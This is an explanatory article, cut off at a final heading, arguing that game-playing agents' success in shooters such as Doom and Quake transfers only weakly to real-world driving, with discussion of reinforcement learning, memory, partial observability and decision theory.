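# Why success in simulated shooter games does not transfer directly to real-world driving

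## The argument and the terms it uses

A first-person shooter is a video game in which the player sees a three-dimensional world through a character's eyes and scores by shooting opponents. Since 2016, neural networks have learned to play such games with only the screen as input during a match. A familiar argument holds that good play in a shooter shows very little about driving on a public road, and that the two tasks are only superficially alike. In both, a system receives images, outputs a few controls, and shares the space with other moving agents.

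Three papers, all with the computer scientist Vladlen Koltun as last author, link research on shooter games to research on driving. *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) described the network that won one track of a competition for programs that play the shooter Doom. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open simulator of city driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used self-play, a method well known from games, to train a driving network entirely inside a simulator named Gigaflow.

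### Two decision problems

Playing a shooter game and driving a car have the same basic structure. The state of the world at each moment is everything that affects what happens next. The agent senses part of that state, called its observation, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which in all the work discussed here is mostly a neural network. When the observation leaves out something that matters, such as a pedestrian behind a van, the task is partially observable.

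A reactive policy maps the current observation o_t to an action a_t = π(o_t), with no memory and no search over possible futures. A policy with memory computes a_t = π(o_1, …, o_t), so an observation from ten seconds ago can still change the current action. An agent plans if, at the time of decision, it predicts the consequences of several courses of action, compares them, and picks one.

The 2016 Doom competition is a good example of a shooter arena because its organizers wrote down exactly how it was scored. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes a deathmatch, in which every player fights every other. The programs, or bots, received the screen image and the figures a human player would see on it, such as health and ammunition. The game ran at 35 frames per second and did not pause for slow bots. A match lasted ten minutes, and the score was kills minus suicides.

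Under that rule, a bot lost no points when an opponent killed it. It reappeared at once, as far from the other players as possible, and nothing could hurt it for two seconds. The bot that Dosovitskiy and Koltun entered won its track despite dying 83 times in two hours of play, while the runner-up died five times. The organizers evidently saw the problem, because for 2017 they added a ten-second wait after each death to reward survival over what Wydmuch and colleagues call "reckless killing".

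Failures must be much rarer in driving than in a shooter game. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km of human driving, and a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Even at the San Francisco rate, a driver averaging 30 km/h would drive for more than 800 hours between crashes.

| | Doom deathmatch, 2016 rules | Drive across a city |
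|---|---|---|
| What the agent senses | Screen image, health, ammunition | Cameras and other sensors, speed, position, usually a route |
| What it can do | Press combinations of buttons to move, turn and shoot | Steer, accelerate, brake |
| What counts as success | Kills minus suicides | Arriving, without harm or offence, at a tolerable pace |
| How long an episode lasts | Ten minutes | As long as the trip takes |
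| What failure costs | A moment's position on the map | Damage, injury or death |
| Who enforces the rules | The game engine, which makes most breaches impossible | Police and courts, after the fact |
| Who else is there | Opponents to shoot | People to share the road with |

### How a policy learns, and how researchers test it

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The agent starts out acting more or less at random, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The designer has to write the reward, and only what is in it counts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, built a driving reward from five terms: it rose with speed and with progress toward the goal, and fell with collision damage, with overlap onto the sidewalk and with overlap into the opposite lane. Red lights did not enter into it, so the trained network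 had no reason to stop at one. (The Doom winner was a near relative of this method. It too learned from its own trials, but by forecasting its health, ammunition and kills, where standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward.)

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions of human or other expert drivers, without using a reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one network this way on about 14 hours of human driving in their simulator. The method is weak in situations the recordings don't cover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes such recordings as "a fixed and narrow distribution of human demonstrations", and recordings of careful drivers rarely show what to do half a second before a crash.

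Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other players are copies of the agent in training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also counts play against past versions of the agent. Self-play is attractive because, as *TerraZero* (2026) explains, the traffic around the policy improves as the policy does, so harder situations arise without anyone designing them. The method also produced the breakthroughs in the board game Go and the team game Dota. In self-play on a simulated road, one network drives every car. At first the cars crash constantly, but after enough practice they merge, queue and give way.

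Driving policies can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers feed a policy the log of a human drive and score how closely its choices match the human's. The policy never drives, so its mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it meets next. A policy that drifts slightly to the right at every step may score almost perfectly in an open-loop test but drive off the road in a closed-loop one, because each small error carries it further from anything in its training data. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) makes this criticism of open-loop scores and explains that researchers run closed-loop tests in simulation because trying out automated driving directly in public traffic would be unsafe and unethical. A deathmatch is already a closed-loop test, so shooter results do reflect the consequences of an agent's mistakes, though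 they have other problems as evidence about driving.

### The premises

Versions of the argument surface whenever a game result makes news. In 2022 Sony announced that its program GT Sophy had beaten champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) that real drivers must deal with cyclists, pedestrians, animals, objects falling off trucks, bad weather and breakdowns. "None of that stuff shows up" in games, he said. Applied to shooters and set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

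1. In an arena with fixed rules, the current view nearly settles what a good action is.
2. On a public road it does not, because relevant facts are hidden, the right action depends on the destination, some harm is irreversible, the law binds the driver, and other people respond to what the driver does.
3. A simulator differs from the physical world.
4. So success in an arena is weak evidence of the ability to drive.

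The claim about arenas is weaker than it may sound, because Doom is also partially observable. *ViZDoom* (2018), a paper on training agents for the game, gives the player's field of view as 90 to 110 degrees, so an opponent behind the agent is as invisible as the pedestrian behind the van. In the competition, a bot could ignore this and still win. Wydmuch and colleagues observed that the 2016 bots seemed to use no memory, since they did not chase opponents who left their field of view, yet the best of them coped easily with the game's built-in computer players. None came close to a competent human, though, and the organizers judged them poor at defence, escape and exploration. The premise therefore holds for beating the other programs of 2016, but it may well fail for expert play.

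The claim about roads combines several different kinds of difficulty. One is that the correct action depends on the destination. Two cars can stand at the same junction with the same view ahead when one needs to turn left and the other needs to go straight. Reading the image better won't resolve this, but adding the route to the observation is a simple fix. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did so by giving each network a running instruction to turn or keep straight, which a reactive policy can follow.

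Hidden facts are harder to handle because nobody can supply them as an input. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list the goals and intentions of other drivers, objects out of sight, and sensor errors. The driver has to infer these things or leave a margin for them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe a case in which a pedestrian strays onto the road while another car is closing fast from behind, so braking too hard may cause a rear-end collision. How hard to brake depends on the car behind, which a forward-facing camera does not show.

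The same premise also includes irreversible harm, which makes errors more serious without changing what the driver knows. An error rate low enough to win a deathmatch can therefore be intolerable on a road. Law and other people add requirements that may not be visible in the scene, such as which of two drivers should yield.

Peter Wurman of Sony AI told Scientific American that the software of most games sets the rules and keeps players from harming one another, but GT Sophy had to learn racing etiquette, pressing its opponents without running into them. A racing game is therefore better evidence about driving than a shooter is, at least on this point.

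The premise about simulators is independent of the other two, and it applies to driving simulators as well as to Doom. In the first version of CARLA, a pedestrian hit by a car disappeared, and a new one soon appeared somewhere else. Later simulators are better, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues still concede that engineers will have to use techniques for transferring a policy from simulation to reality before anyone can make claims about the physical world. Even if a policy could cope with hidden facts, destinations and dense traffic in simulation, this objection would therefore still apply.

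The conclusion is that success in a simulated game is weak evidence of real-world driving ability, which still allows it to be some evidence. J. Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, drew a positive lesson from GT Sophy's racing result. Developers of automated cars tended to use physics-based optimization for motion planning and learned networks for perception and prediction. GT Sophy's networks had learned motion planning as well, and Gerdes told Scientific American that developers should revisit some of their preconceptions about that division.

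### Three things that might transfer

Shladover and Gerdes can both be right because "transfer" can refer to the trained network, the method that trained it, or how confident success in one setting should make us about another. The argument's premises apply differently to each meaning.

Moving the trained network means copying its learned weights into a car. This wouldn't work for a Doom bot, because its outputs are presses of game buttons, such as the one that fires a gun. The network can also fail within Doom when only the scenery changes. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained an agent in one maze, where it averaged 33.6 kills per episode. When they changed only the wall textures, the average fell to 3.9. An agent trained on many different textures averaged 22.6 on textures new to it. More generally, NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* says that a shift in colours or positions on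 the screen can be enough to make a trained agent useless. For the Doom bot, the gap between simulator and world is almost enough by itself to rule out transfer, and the points about memory and law hardly matter. Whether a network trained in a driving simulator can transfer is a much more open question. *Argus* (2026) is a recent attempt to get from self-play on simply rendered camera images to driving with real cameras.

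Moving the training method to driving means keeping only the way of learning, with a new network, new controls and a new reward. One Doom winner was reactive, but this matters little here because the same methods can train networks with memory. It is uncertain whether anyone can write a reward that captures lawful and considerate driving, and whether self-play suits driving at all. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving is probably not zero-sum, because two drivers who collide at a merge both lose.

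Results so far are mixed. The Gigaflow policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks, all simulated. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used broadly the same method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, aiming to run a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA test routes where Gigaflow's had scored 93. The comparison is not a clean test of the method, because their two networks trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving, against Gigaflow's 9,500, and neither of them had practised on CARLA's maps. It does suggest that transferring a method can be difficult even when it is possible.

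Confidence is a matter of inference, and a little probability makes it exact. Let E be the event that a certain kind of system wins in an arena, and H the hypothesis that the same kind of system, trained for the road, would drive safely. Bayes' rule gives

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the kinds of system that could drive safely would win in the arena, and that 60% of the unsafe kinds would. The fraction is then 1.5, and a win raises the odds that a system could drive safely from 1 to 100 to only 1.5 to 100. If 90% of the safe kinds but only 1% of the unsafe kinds could pass a different test, the fraction would be 90, and passing would raise the same starting odds to 90 to 100, which is nearly even.

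If a policy with no memory can win a deathmatch, then so can many systems that would never allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. This raises P(E | not H) and lowers the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), toward 1. A closed-loop driving test with junctions, occlusions and dense traffic deserves more weight because it screens out more of those systems, though it still misses any whose faults appear only with real sensors, real tyres or real people.

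## What shooter-game agents achieved by reacting to the current screen

A win in an arena counts for less if a simple agent can achieve it. The winner of the harder track of the 2016 Doom competition is a good test case because it had no memory and its designers published exactly how it chose its actions.

### Direct future prediction

Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained a network to forecast how each possible button press would change a few numbers shown on the screen, a method they called direct future prediction. During play, the agent presses the buttons with the best forecast.

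The network takes in the current grayscale image, which is only 84 by 84 pixels in the basic version, and measurements of the agent's health, ammunition and kills so far. The remaining input is a goal vector g, a list of weights that sets how much each future change in those measurements is worth.

For every action, the network predicts how the measurements will have changed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps later. Most of the experiments used the "Battle" scenario, in which the agent fights monsters in a maze and picks up health kits and ammunition. The agent can press any combination of eight buttons, which makes 2^8 = 256 actions. With three measurements and six points in time, the network makes 256 × 3 × 6 = 4,608 predictions at every step.

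Training needs no human examples. The agent begins by pressing buttons at random and logging what happens. If it turned left and fired at some step, then 32 steps later its own log contains what became of its health, ammunition and kills. Write f_i for the actual changes after logged step i, o_i for the observation at that step (image and measurements), a_i for the action and g_i for the goal. Training adjusts the network F to reduce the squared error of its forecasts:

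loss = Σ_i ‖F(o_i, a_i, g_i) − f_i‖²

This is ordinary regression, the technique used to fit a curve to data. As the forecasts improve, the agent follows them more often and acts at random less often, so the play added to the log gets better.

At time t, the agent computes g · F(o_t, a, g) for every action a, which multiplies each predicted change by its weight and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In Battle, the weights were 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills, on scales where one unit meant 7.5 pieces of ammunition, 30 points of health or one kill. One predicted kill therefore counted as much as a predicted gain of 60 health points at the same future step. The forecasts for 1, 2 and 4 steps ahead helped in training, but the agent chose actions using only those for 8, 16 and 32 steps, and gave the 32-step forecast twice the weight of each of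 the other two.

Doom runs at 35 frames per second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted about 0.114 seconds. The agent's longest forecast, at 32 steps, reached 3.66 seconds ahead. Events after that had no direct influence on the agent's choice of action.

The agent compared the predicted outcomes of its possible next button presses, but it never worked out a sequence of actions such as retreating, fetching ammunition and coming back. The predictions accounted for its later actions only as an average of how it had behaved in training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun describe the model as "purely reactive".

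It was still very good at Battle. In episodes of at most one minute, it averaged 33.5 kills, compared with 5.6 for A3C, then the leading reinforcement learning method, and 1.2 for DQN, which is known for learning Atari games. In "Battle 2", which has a more complicated maze, it averaged 16.5 kills, compared with 6.7 for A3C and 0.4 for DQN. In the easiest scenario, where the agent only had to gather health kits in a square room, it did no better than A3C.

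Much of the advantage seems to have come from richer feedback in training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun retrained the agent in Battle mazes with varied wall textures, where the full method averaged 22.6 kills and a version that predicted only kills, and only 32 steps ahead, averaged 5.0. Learning to predict health and ammunition as well evidently made the network better at killing, probably because kills alone are too rare to learn from quickly.

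### Why reacting was enough in 2016

In the Full Deathmatch track, which used maps the entrants had never seen, the agent scored 256 and the runner-up 164, a margin of 56%. The runner-up, Arnold, built by Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot, had memory, unlike the winner. The comparison is messy, though, so the result is weaker evidence that memory was unnecessary than it looks.

Wydmuch and colleagues describe Arnold as consisting of two networks. One steered it around the map. The other aimed and fired, and only that network had a recurrent memory, an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. A classifier switched control to the aiming network whenever it detected an enemy on the screen. The aiming network therefore lost control just as an opponent slipped out of view, when its memory would have been most useful. Arnold's designers also hard-coded it to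 crouch constantly, which protected it from many shots because none of the bots could aim up or down. The winner's designers also used a fixed rule to choose its weapons.

Several features of the arena favoured an agent with a four-second horizon. A shot hits or misses almost at once, and no scored event took longer than a kill. The screen displayed health and ammunition, so the agent did not need to keep track of them. Losing sight of an opponent mattered little because another would soon appear, and many bots made the task easier by circling in one place and waiting for targets. Being killed by an opponent did not lower the score.

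Most entrants on that track were also weak. Five of the seven scored 51 or less, and two of those finished below zero because they killed themselves more often than they killed anyone else. Wydmuch and colleagues had expected the unfamiliar maps to reward strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to wait. A competent player would have made such decisions, but an agent could win the track without them.

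In this competition, therefore, the current view was almost enough to determine a good action, though partly for reasons that have little to do with shooters in general. Stronger opponents or a different scoring rule could have made the current view insufficient on the same maps.

### New walls, new mazes and new goals

An agent that reacts to the screen depends heavily on what the screen looks like. The Battle agent, which did badly when the wall textures changed, did even worse in the Battle 2 maze, averaging 1.6 kills per episode. Battle 2 is harder, but an agent trained there averaged 17.1, so difficulty accounts for only part of the drop. The table gives average kills for three of the agents that Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared.

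| Tested in | Trained in Battle | Trained in Battle with many textures | Trained in Battle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 33.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Battle, new textures | 3.9 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Battle 2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Battle 2, new textures | 1.7 | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Training with many textures largely solved the problem of new textures, though the agent did slightly worse in the original maze. The training helped much less with the new layout, where that agent still made only 5.4 kills. Varied training helped mainly with the kinds of change it had included. For the competition, the designers used a larger network and trained it in a version of the complicated maze with many textures.

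The goal vector was supposed to let a user change the agent's goal without retraining it. The standard agent, which had trained with a single goal, did poorly when given new ones. When told to maximize health alone, it finished its episodes with an average health of 2.7, while an agent that had trained with a new random set of positive weights in every episode finished with 77.8. When told to maximize kills alone, the standard agent made 11.5 kills, about a third of its usual number, and ended with almost no ammunition.

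The lack of ammunition probably resulted from the short horizon as well as the narrow training. Dosovitskiy and Koltun also trained an agent on a wider range of goals, including some with negative weights. Even this agent killed more monsters when its goal also gave some value to health and ammunition (28.9) than when its goal was only kills (24.6). Ammunition saved now may allow a kill twenty seconds later, but the agent's forecast covers less than four seconds, so it cannot include that kill. By giving ammunition its own value, the designers supplied some of the long-range planning that the agent lacked.

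### Opponents with memory, and human players

In 2017 the organizers re-entered the previous year's winner as a baseline, and it came third with 221 points. A revised Arnold scored 275, and a bot named YanShi scored 273. Arnold's designers had dropped the separate navigation network and taught the bot to sidestep. YanShi combined the code of a 2016 winner with an object detector, a method for building a map as it moved, a tree search over possible moves and a set of handwritten rules.

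The other teams had had a year to prepare and could train against the old winner, which stayed the same. Besides the new wait after each death, crouching was no longer possible and the maps were smaller. The results therefore don't establish that memory and planning had overtaken reacting. Wydmuch and colleagues still saw little sign of memory in any of the bots, which often walked past each other without giving chase.

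Humans still played better than the bots. One of the organizers could consistently beat every 2017 bot by a considerable margin, although it took some effort. The organizers also measured the percentage of each bot's shots fired while an enemy was in view. This is usually close to 100% for human players, but it ranged from 37% to 76% for the bots on the unfamiliar maps. Some bots fired wildly at walls with certain textures, apparently ones they had not seen in training.

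Some of the bots' skill also came from their designers. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) catalogued the aids that designers had added to competition agents, such as extra rewards, scripted actions and easier opponents early in training. They then tried some of these on a standard DQN agent in Doom. Splitting the agent by hand into one network for navigation and one for combat helped most, raising its average score from below one to about three. A competition win therefore partly reflects the designers' knowledge of Doom, which would be of little use on a road.

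*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a training system that could run Doom at more than 100,000 frames per second on a single computer. Agents trained with it had recurrent memory and scored well above the 2016 agent, direct future prediction, in both Battle and Battle 2. The study does not show how much memory contributed, because the training algorithm and the amount of practice also changed.

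The same group's agents then played two full game modes with nearly all the controls a human player has, including those for choosing weapons and using doors and lifts. They won every match against the game's scripted bots at the highest difficulty, even though the bots had full access to the game state. In deathmatch, the average score was 80.5 to 12.6.

Petrenko and colleagues trained a still stronger agent by having it play against copies of itself and other learning agents. In 100 one-on-one matches against an agent that had practised only on the scripted bots, it won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. The losing agent had seemed unbeatable against the bots, but it had learned little beyond how to beat them. Neither agent played as well as expert humans, who can locate opponents by sounds these agents could not hear, such as gunfire or the pickup of ammunition.

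### Capture the flag

The best-known claim of human-level play in a shooter comes from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams start from opposite bases. To score, a player must find the other team's base, pick up its flag and carry it home, and the capture counts only if the player's own flag is there. Each match lasted five minutes on a randomly generated map.

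On a new map, the current view gives a player little information about where to go. A player holding the enemy flag in a corridor needs to know the way home, and may have last seen it a minute earlier. The designers therefore gave the agent several forms of memory. One recurrent network updated at every step, 15 times a second. Another updated every 5 to 20 steps, roughly once every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and gave the fast network a slower-changing prediction of what would come next. Both could write to and read from an external memory.

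Early in a match, the agent mostly recalled its own path. Once it had found the entrances to the two bases, it mainly recalled memories from those places. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested pairs of agents on fetching flags with no opponents present. Pairs averaged 37 flags per match with the slow network and 23 without it. This difference shows the value of a second timescale, not of memory as a whole, because even the reduced agent had a recurrent network. Only agents with both timescales waited in the enemy base for a flag to reappear, a familiar human tactic.

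The agents beat the tournament's 40 human players, all of whom had experience of first-person games. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than teams of two humans. Fast reactions contributed to this. The agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for the humans, and 80% of their shots hit, against 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than the humans, so accuracy alone cannot explain the result.

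Two professional game testers learned to beat a fixed pair of agents consistently after six hours of practice on one complicated map. They did this by mapping the routes the agents usually took and coordinating their own runs to avoid them. On maps that changed every match, the same testers won only 25% of games.

The Quake result counts against the claim that a good action in a shooter depends almost entirely on the current view, because changing the objective and the map was enough to make memory valuable. It is also somewhat better evidence of general ability than the Doom result, because finding the way back through an unfamiliar building is a skill the 2016 winner lacked.

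### Shooter-playing agents in 2025 and 2026

Doom has since become a starting point for developing algorithms. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) recommends using it before moving on to more complex first-person games, citing its "relatively straightforward rules and moderate complexity". In much of the newer work, researchers train a single network to play many games, often starting from a model already trained on images and text.

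Some of these networks are still reactive. *Cortex* (2026), which presents an agent that learned Quake by imitation, compares NitroGen, which looks at one frame and produces a run of 16 actions, with P2P, which keeps a history of 200 frames. NitroGen trained on 40,000 hours of internet videos that showed players' controller inputs on the screen. According to *Cortex*, finishing the opening level of Quake is harder than the short fights in most Doom benchmarks because the player has to follow a winding route over several floors, open doors, find a button on a wall, ride lifts, and recover after getting lost among walls that look alike.

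In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several general game agents on ten short Doom scenarios. NitroGen scored −0.08 and the open version of P2P scored 0.06, on a scale that can go below zero. A long history was evidently not enough to play well. The best earlier agent, GameWAM, scored 0.39, and the larger of their two models scored 0.72. Its input is the current screen and a record of its last four turns, with images for only the latest two. That record covers less than a second of play at 200 milliseconds per turn, the rate in its training data.

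They wrote sixteen simple games for reinforcement learning and did not use Doom or any of the other test games for it. The sixteen games exercised skills such as aiming, fighting, navigating and driving, with varied scenery, cameras, layouts and controls. Training on more games improved transfer. With the total amount of practice held constant, the smaller model's success rate on a set of Minecraft tasks rose from 39% after training on two games to 52% after training on all sixteen. This transfer was much broader than the Battle agent's, although all of it was between games. It was also uneven, since the smaller model became much better at precise shooting in Doom but worse at fighting on the move.

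Large general-purpose models have a different weakness: they respond slowly. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in a new multiplayer shooter, both with the game pausing for each decision and with it running continuously. On a single-player level where the agent collects coins under fire, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 with pauses. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds whether or not the model had responded, it scored 0.16, below the 0.37 of a simple rule-based bot. Its typical response took 3.2 seconds, almost as long as the horizon of the 2016 Doom agent. The smallest models answered in about a tenth of a second or less but played badly even with pauses.

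Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the scores with pauses may understate what such models can do with more time to think. But more reasoning would probably not have helped when the game kept running. Giving Gemini a memory and several steps of reasoning raised its typical response time to 5.9 seconds. On a level that required teamwork, these additions improved its play with pauses but worsened it at the fastest setting. Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model running locally, took only about 0.2 seconds with the same additions and still played better with them at a slower setting of 250 milliseconds per step.

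## When reacting is enough: memory, planning and horizon

The 2016 Doom winner did well by reacting to the screen, while the Quake agents benefited from several kinds of memory. According to decision theory, an agent loses nothing by only reacting when it can observe everything relevant to what happens next.

### Deciding from the full state

The standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The agent always knows the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state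 and the chosen action, so knowing earlier states would not improve any prediction.

The agent tries to maximize r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V*(s) of a state is the largest total an agent can expect when it starts there:

V*(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

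Kaelbling and colleagues credit Ronald Howard with the theorem that some fixed mapping from states to actions is optimal from every starting state. To find this mapping, one computes V* and then, for each state, picks the action with the highest total inside the brackets. The resulting policy is reactive. It selects actions without memory or search because V* already accounts for everything that might follow.

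The theorem holds because an agent that returns to the same state faces the same possible futures, and so has no reason to act differently. Deadlines are an exception. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed number of steps left will usually act differently on the last one. In the final seconds of a match, for example, a Doom player may sensibly take a risk that would be foolish earlier. The theorem applies again if the state includes the time remaining.

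A policy is therefore not defective just because it lacks memory and search. Finding the best reactive policy may also be feasible. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argue in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that Markov decision problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that large ones still need better practical algorithms. Efficiency here is relative to the number of states, which can be enormous. For example, thirty cars with 100 possible positions each have 10^60 joint arrangements.

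### Hidden facts and belief states

A driver never observes the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of sensing o after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating an office building. If the robot chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach".

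Their alternative is for the agent to keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates it with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old beliefs to predict the state after the action. The factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief state is a form of memory that contains everything from the agent's past that could help it earn more reward. The agent can therefore react to its belief state as it would to a fully observed state.

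In this framework, an action can both change the world and provide information. A driver who edges out from behind a parked lorry moves forward a little and gains a view of the road. The best policy accounts for both effects.

Meuleau, Kim and colleagues describe computing such policies as highly intractable in general, partly because the best policy may be infinitely large. They searched instead among policies with a fixed amount of memory. That problem is also intractable, but they found it much easier when the task or the policy has additional structure.

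An agent that ignores hidden facts can lose a great deal of reward. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, using a world of two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the second. In the second, action B earns R and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

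An agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1−γ). A fixed policy without memory has to press the same button every time, so at best it earns R once and then loses R at every later step. The totals differ by 2γR/(1−γ), which has no upper limit because R can be any size. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and −98.

Flipping a coin at every step gives an expected total of 0, and Singh and colleagues used this to argue that agents without memory should sometimes act at random. Alternating the buttons earns at least 98, but the agent needs one bit of memory to record which button it pressed last.

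Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even the best memoryless policy may be useless, as Kaelbling (1996) shows in a survey written with Littman, using the example of an agent trying to reach a printer. Any fixed memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average, presumably because the agent loops forever from some starting points.

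These are worst cases. Many partially observable tasks have good memoryless policies that ordinary reinforcement learning can find, and beating the other bots of 2016 at Doom was evidently one such task. A task is dangerous for a memoryless agent when two situations look the same but require different actions, and the stakes are high.

### The child behind the van

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van on a residential street. The current camera frame shows the same van and empty road whether or not a child walked out of sight behind the van two seconds ago.

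The car can either keep its speed or slow down. All the numbers in this example are invented. The delay from slowing for one van carries a penalty of 1 unit, and hitting someone carries a penalty of 1,000,000. We assume that a car that has slowed can always stop in time, and that passing the van takes one second. If a child is behind the van, she steps out during that second with probability 1 in 10. If nobody was seen going behind it, someone steps out with probability 1 in 10 million. We also assume that a child has just disappeared behind the van in 1 of every 100 such frames.

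| Policy | Cost if a child disappeared | Cost if nobody did | Average cost per van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep speed | 100,000 | 0.1 | about 1,000 |
| Always slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remember, and slow only for the child | 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |

A memoryless policy has to treat both histories alike, so its best option is to slow down for every van, at an average cost of 1. Acting at random would not help with this one-off choice, because the average cost would lie between those in the first two rows. The policy with memory has an average cost of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, which is 89% lower.

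With these numbers, the car without memory is slow but safe. It becomes unsafe if children disappear rarely enough. If a child has disappeared in only one frame in a million, the penalty for slowing for every van is still 1, but the penalty for always keeping speed is only about 0.2. The best memoryless policy would then drive past every van at full speed, including one where the camera had shown a child disappearing two seconds earlier. A policy with memory would slow down for that child however rare such cases were. The best memoryless policy stops slowing for vans when children disappear in fewer than about 1 in 111,000 frames.

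The belief update shows how long the memory has to last. Suppose a child hidden behind the van steps into the road with probability 0.1 each second, goes into a house unseen with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays put. If the car is stuck in a queue short of the van and the child has not reappeared, the probability that she is still there is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 after one second, 0.23 after five and 0.04 after ten.

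Because a collision is so harmful, even a 4% chance justifies slowing down. On these numbers, slowing for the child remains worthwhile for 33 seconds after she disappears. The Player-1 agent keeps a record of less than a second, so it would have lost track of her long before then.

### Memory, search and horizon

People may call an agent reactive because it has no memory, because it does not search when it decides, or because it looks only a short way ahead. These are separate limitations. A chess program needs almost no memory, since the board shows nearly everything, but it searches many moves ahead. The Quake agents had memory but did not search. A policy derived from V* has neither memory nor search, yet it can take the distant future into account.

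Search cannot make up for missing memory. A planner that starts from the current frame alone can at best assign the van the average risk for parked vans, so it will make the same choice as the best memoryless policy, however many futures it compares. Remembering the child is also not enough if the agent considers only the next half-second, because it will find no benefit in braking when the van is still three seconds away.

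In most reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets the horizon. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a discounted total of rewards equals the expected undiscounted total when the run has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step. The average length of such a run, 1/(1−γ) steps, is often called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, but a ten-minute trip involves 6,000 decisions.

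The effective horizon is a gradual fade, whereas the Doom agent's forecasts stopped just short of four seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away has 37% of its full weight, falling to 5% at thirty seconds and 0.2% at one minute. When the car sets off, a reward for arriving at the end of the trip has a weight of 0.99^6000, or about 6 × 10^−27, so it has practically no influence on the first turn.

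Designers can lengthen the horizon by raising γ, but the value estimates must then be much more accurate to give the same guarantee about the policy. A γ of about 0.99983 gives an effective horizon of 6,000 decisions. Value iteration, the method Kaelbling and colleagues describe for computing V*, improves its estimates in rounds. If the last two rounds differ by less than ε in every state, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2εγ/(1−γ). That bound is 198ε at γ = 0.99 and about 12,000ε at γ = 0.99983.

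Making decisions less often also extends the horizon in seconds. At one decision a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 seconds, but the car cannot change its action between decisions. Another option is to reward the agent along the way, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did for progress toward the goal. This encourages the agent to head for a distant destination even if arrival is far beyond its horizon.

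### The planning loop

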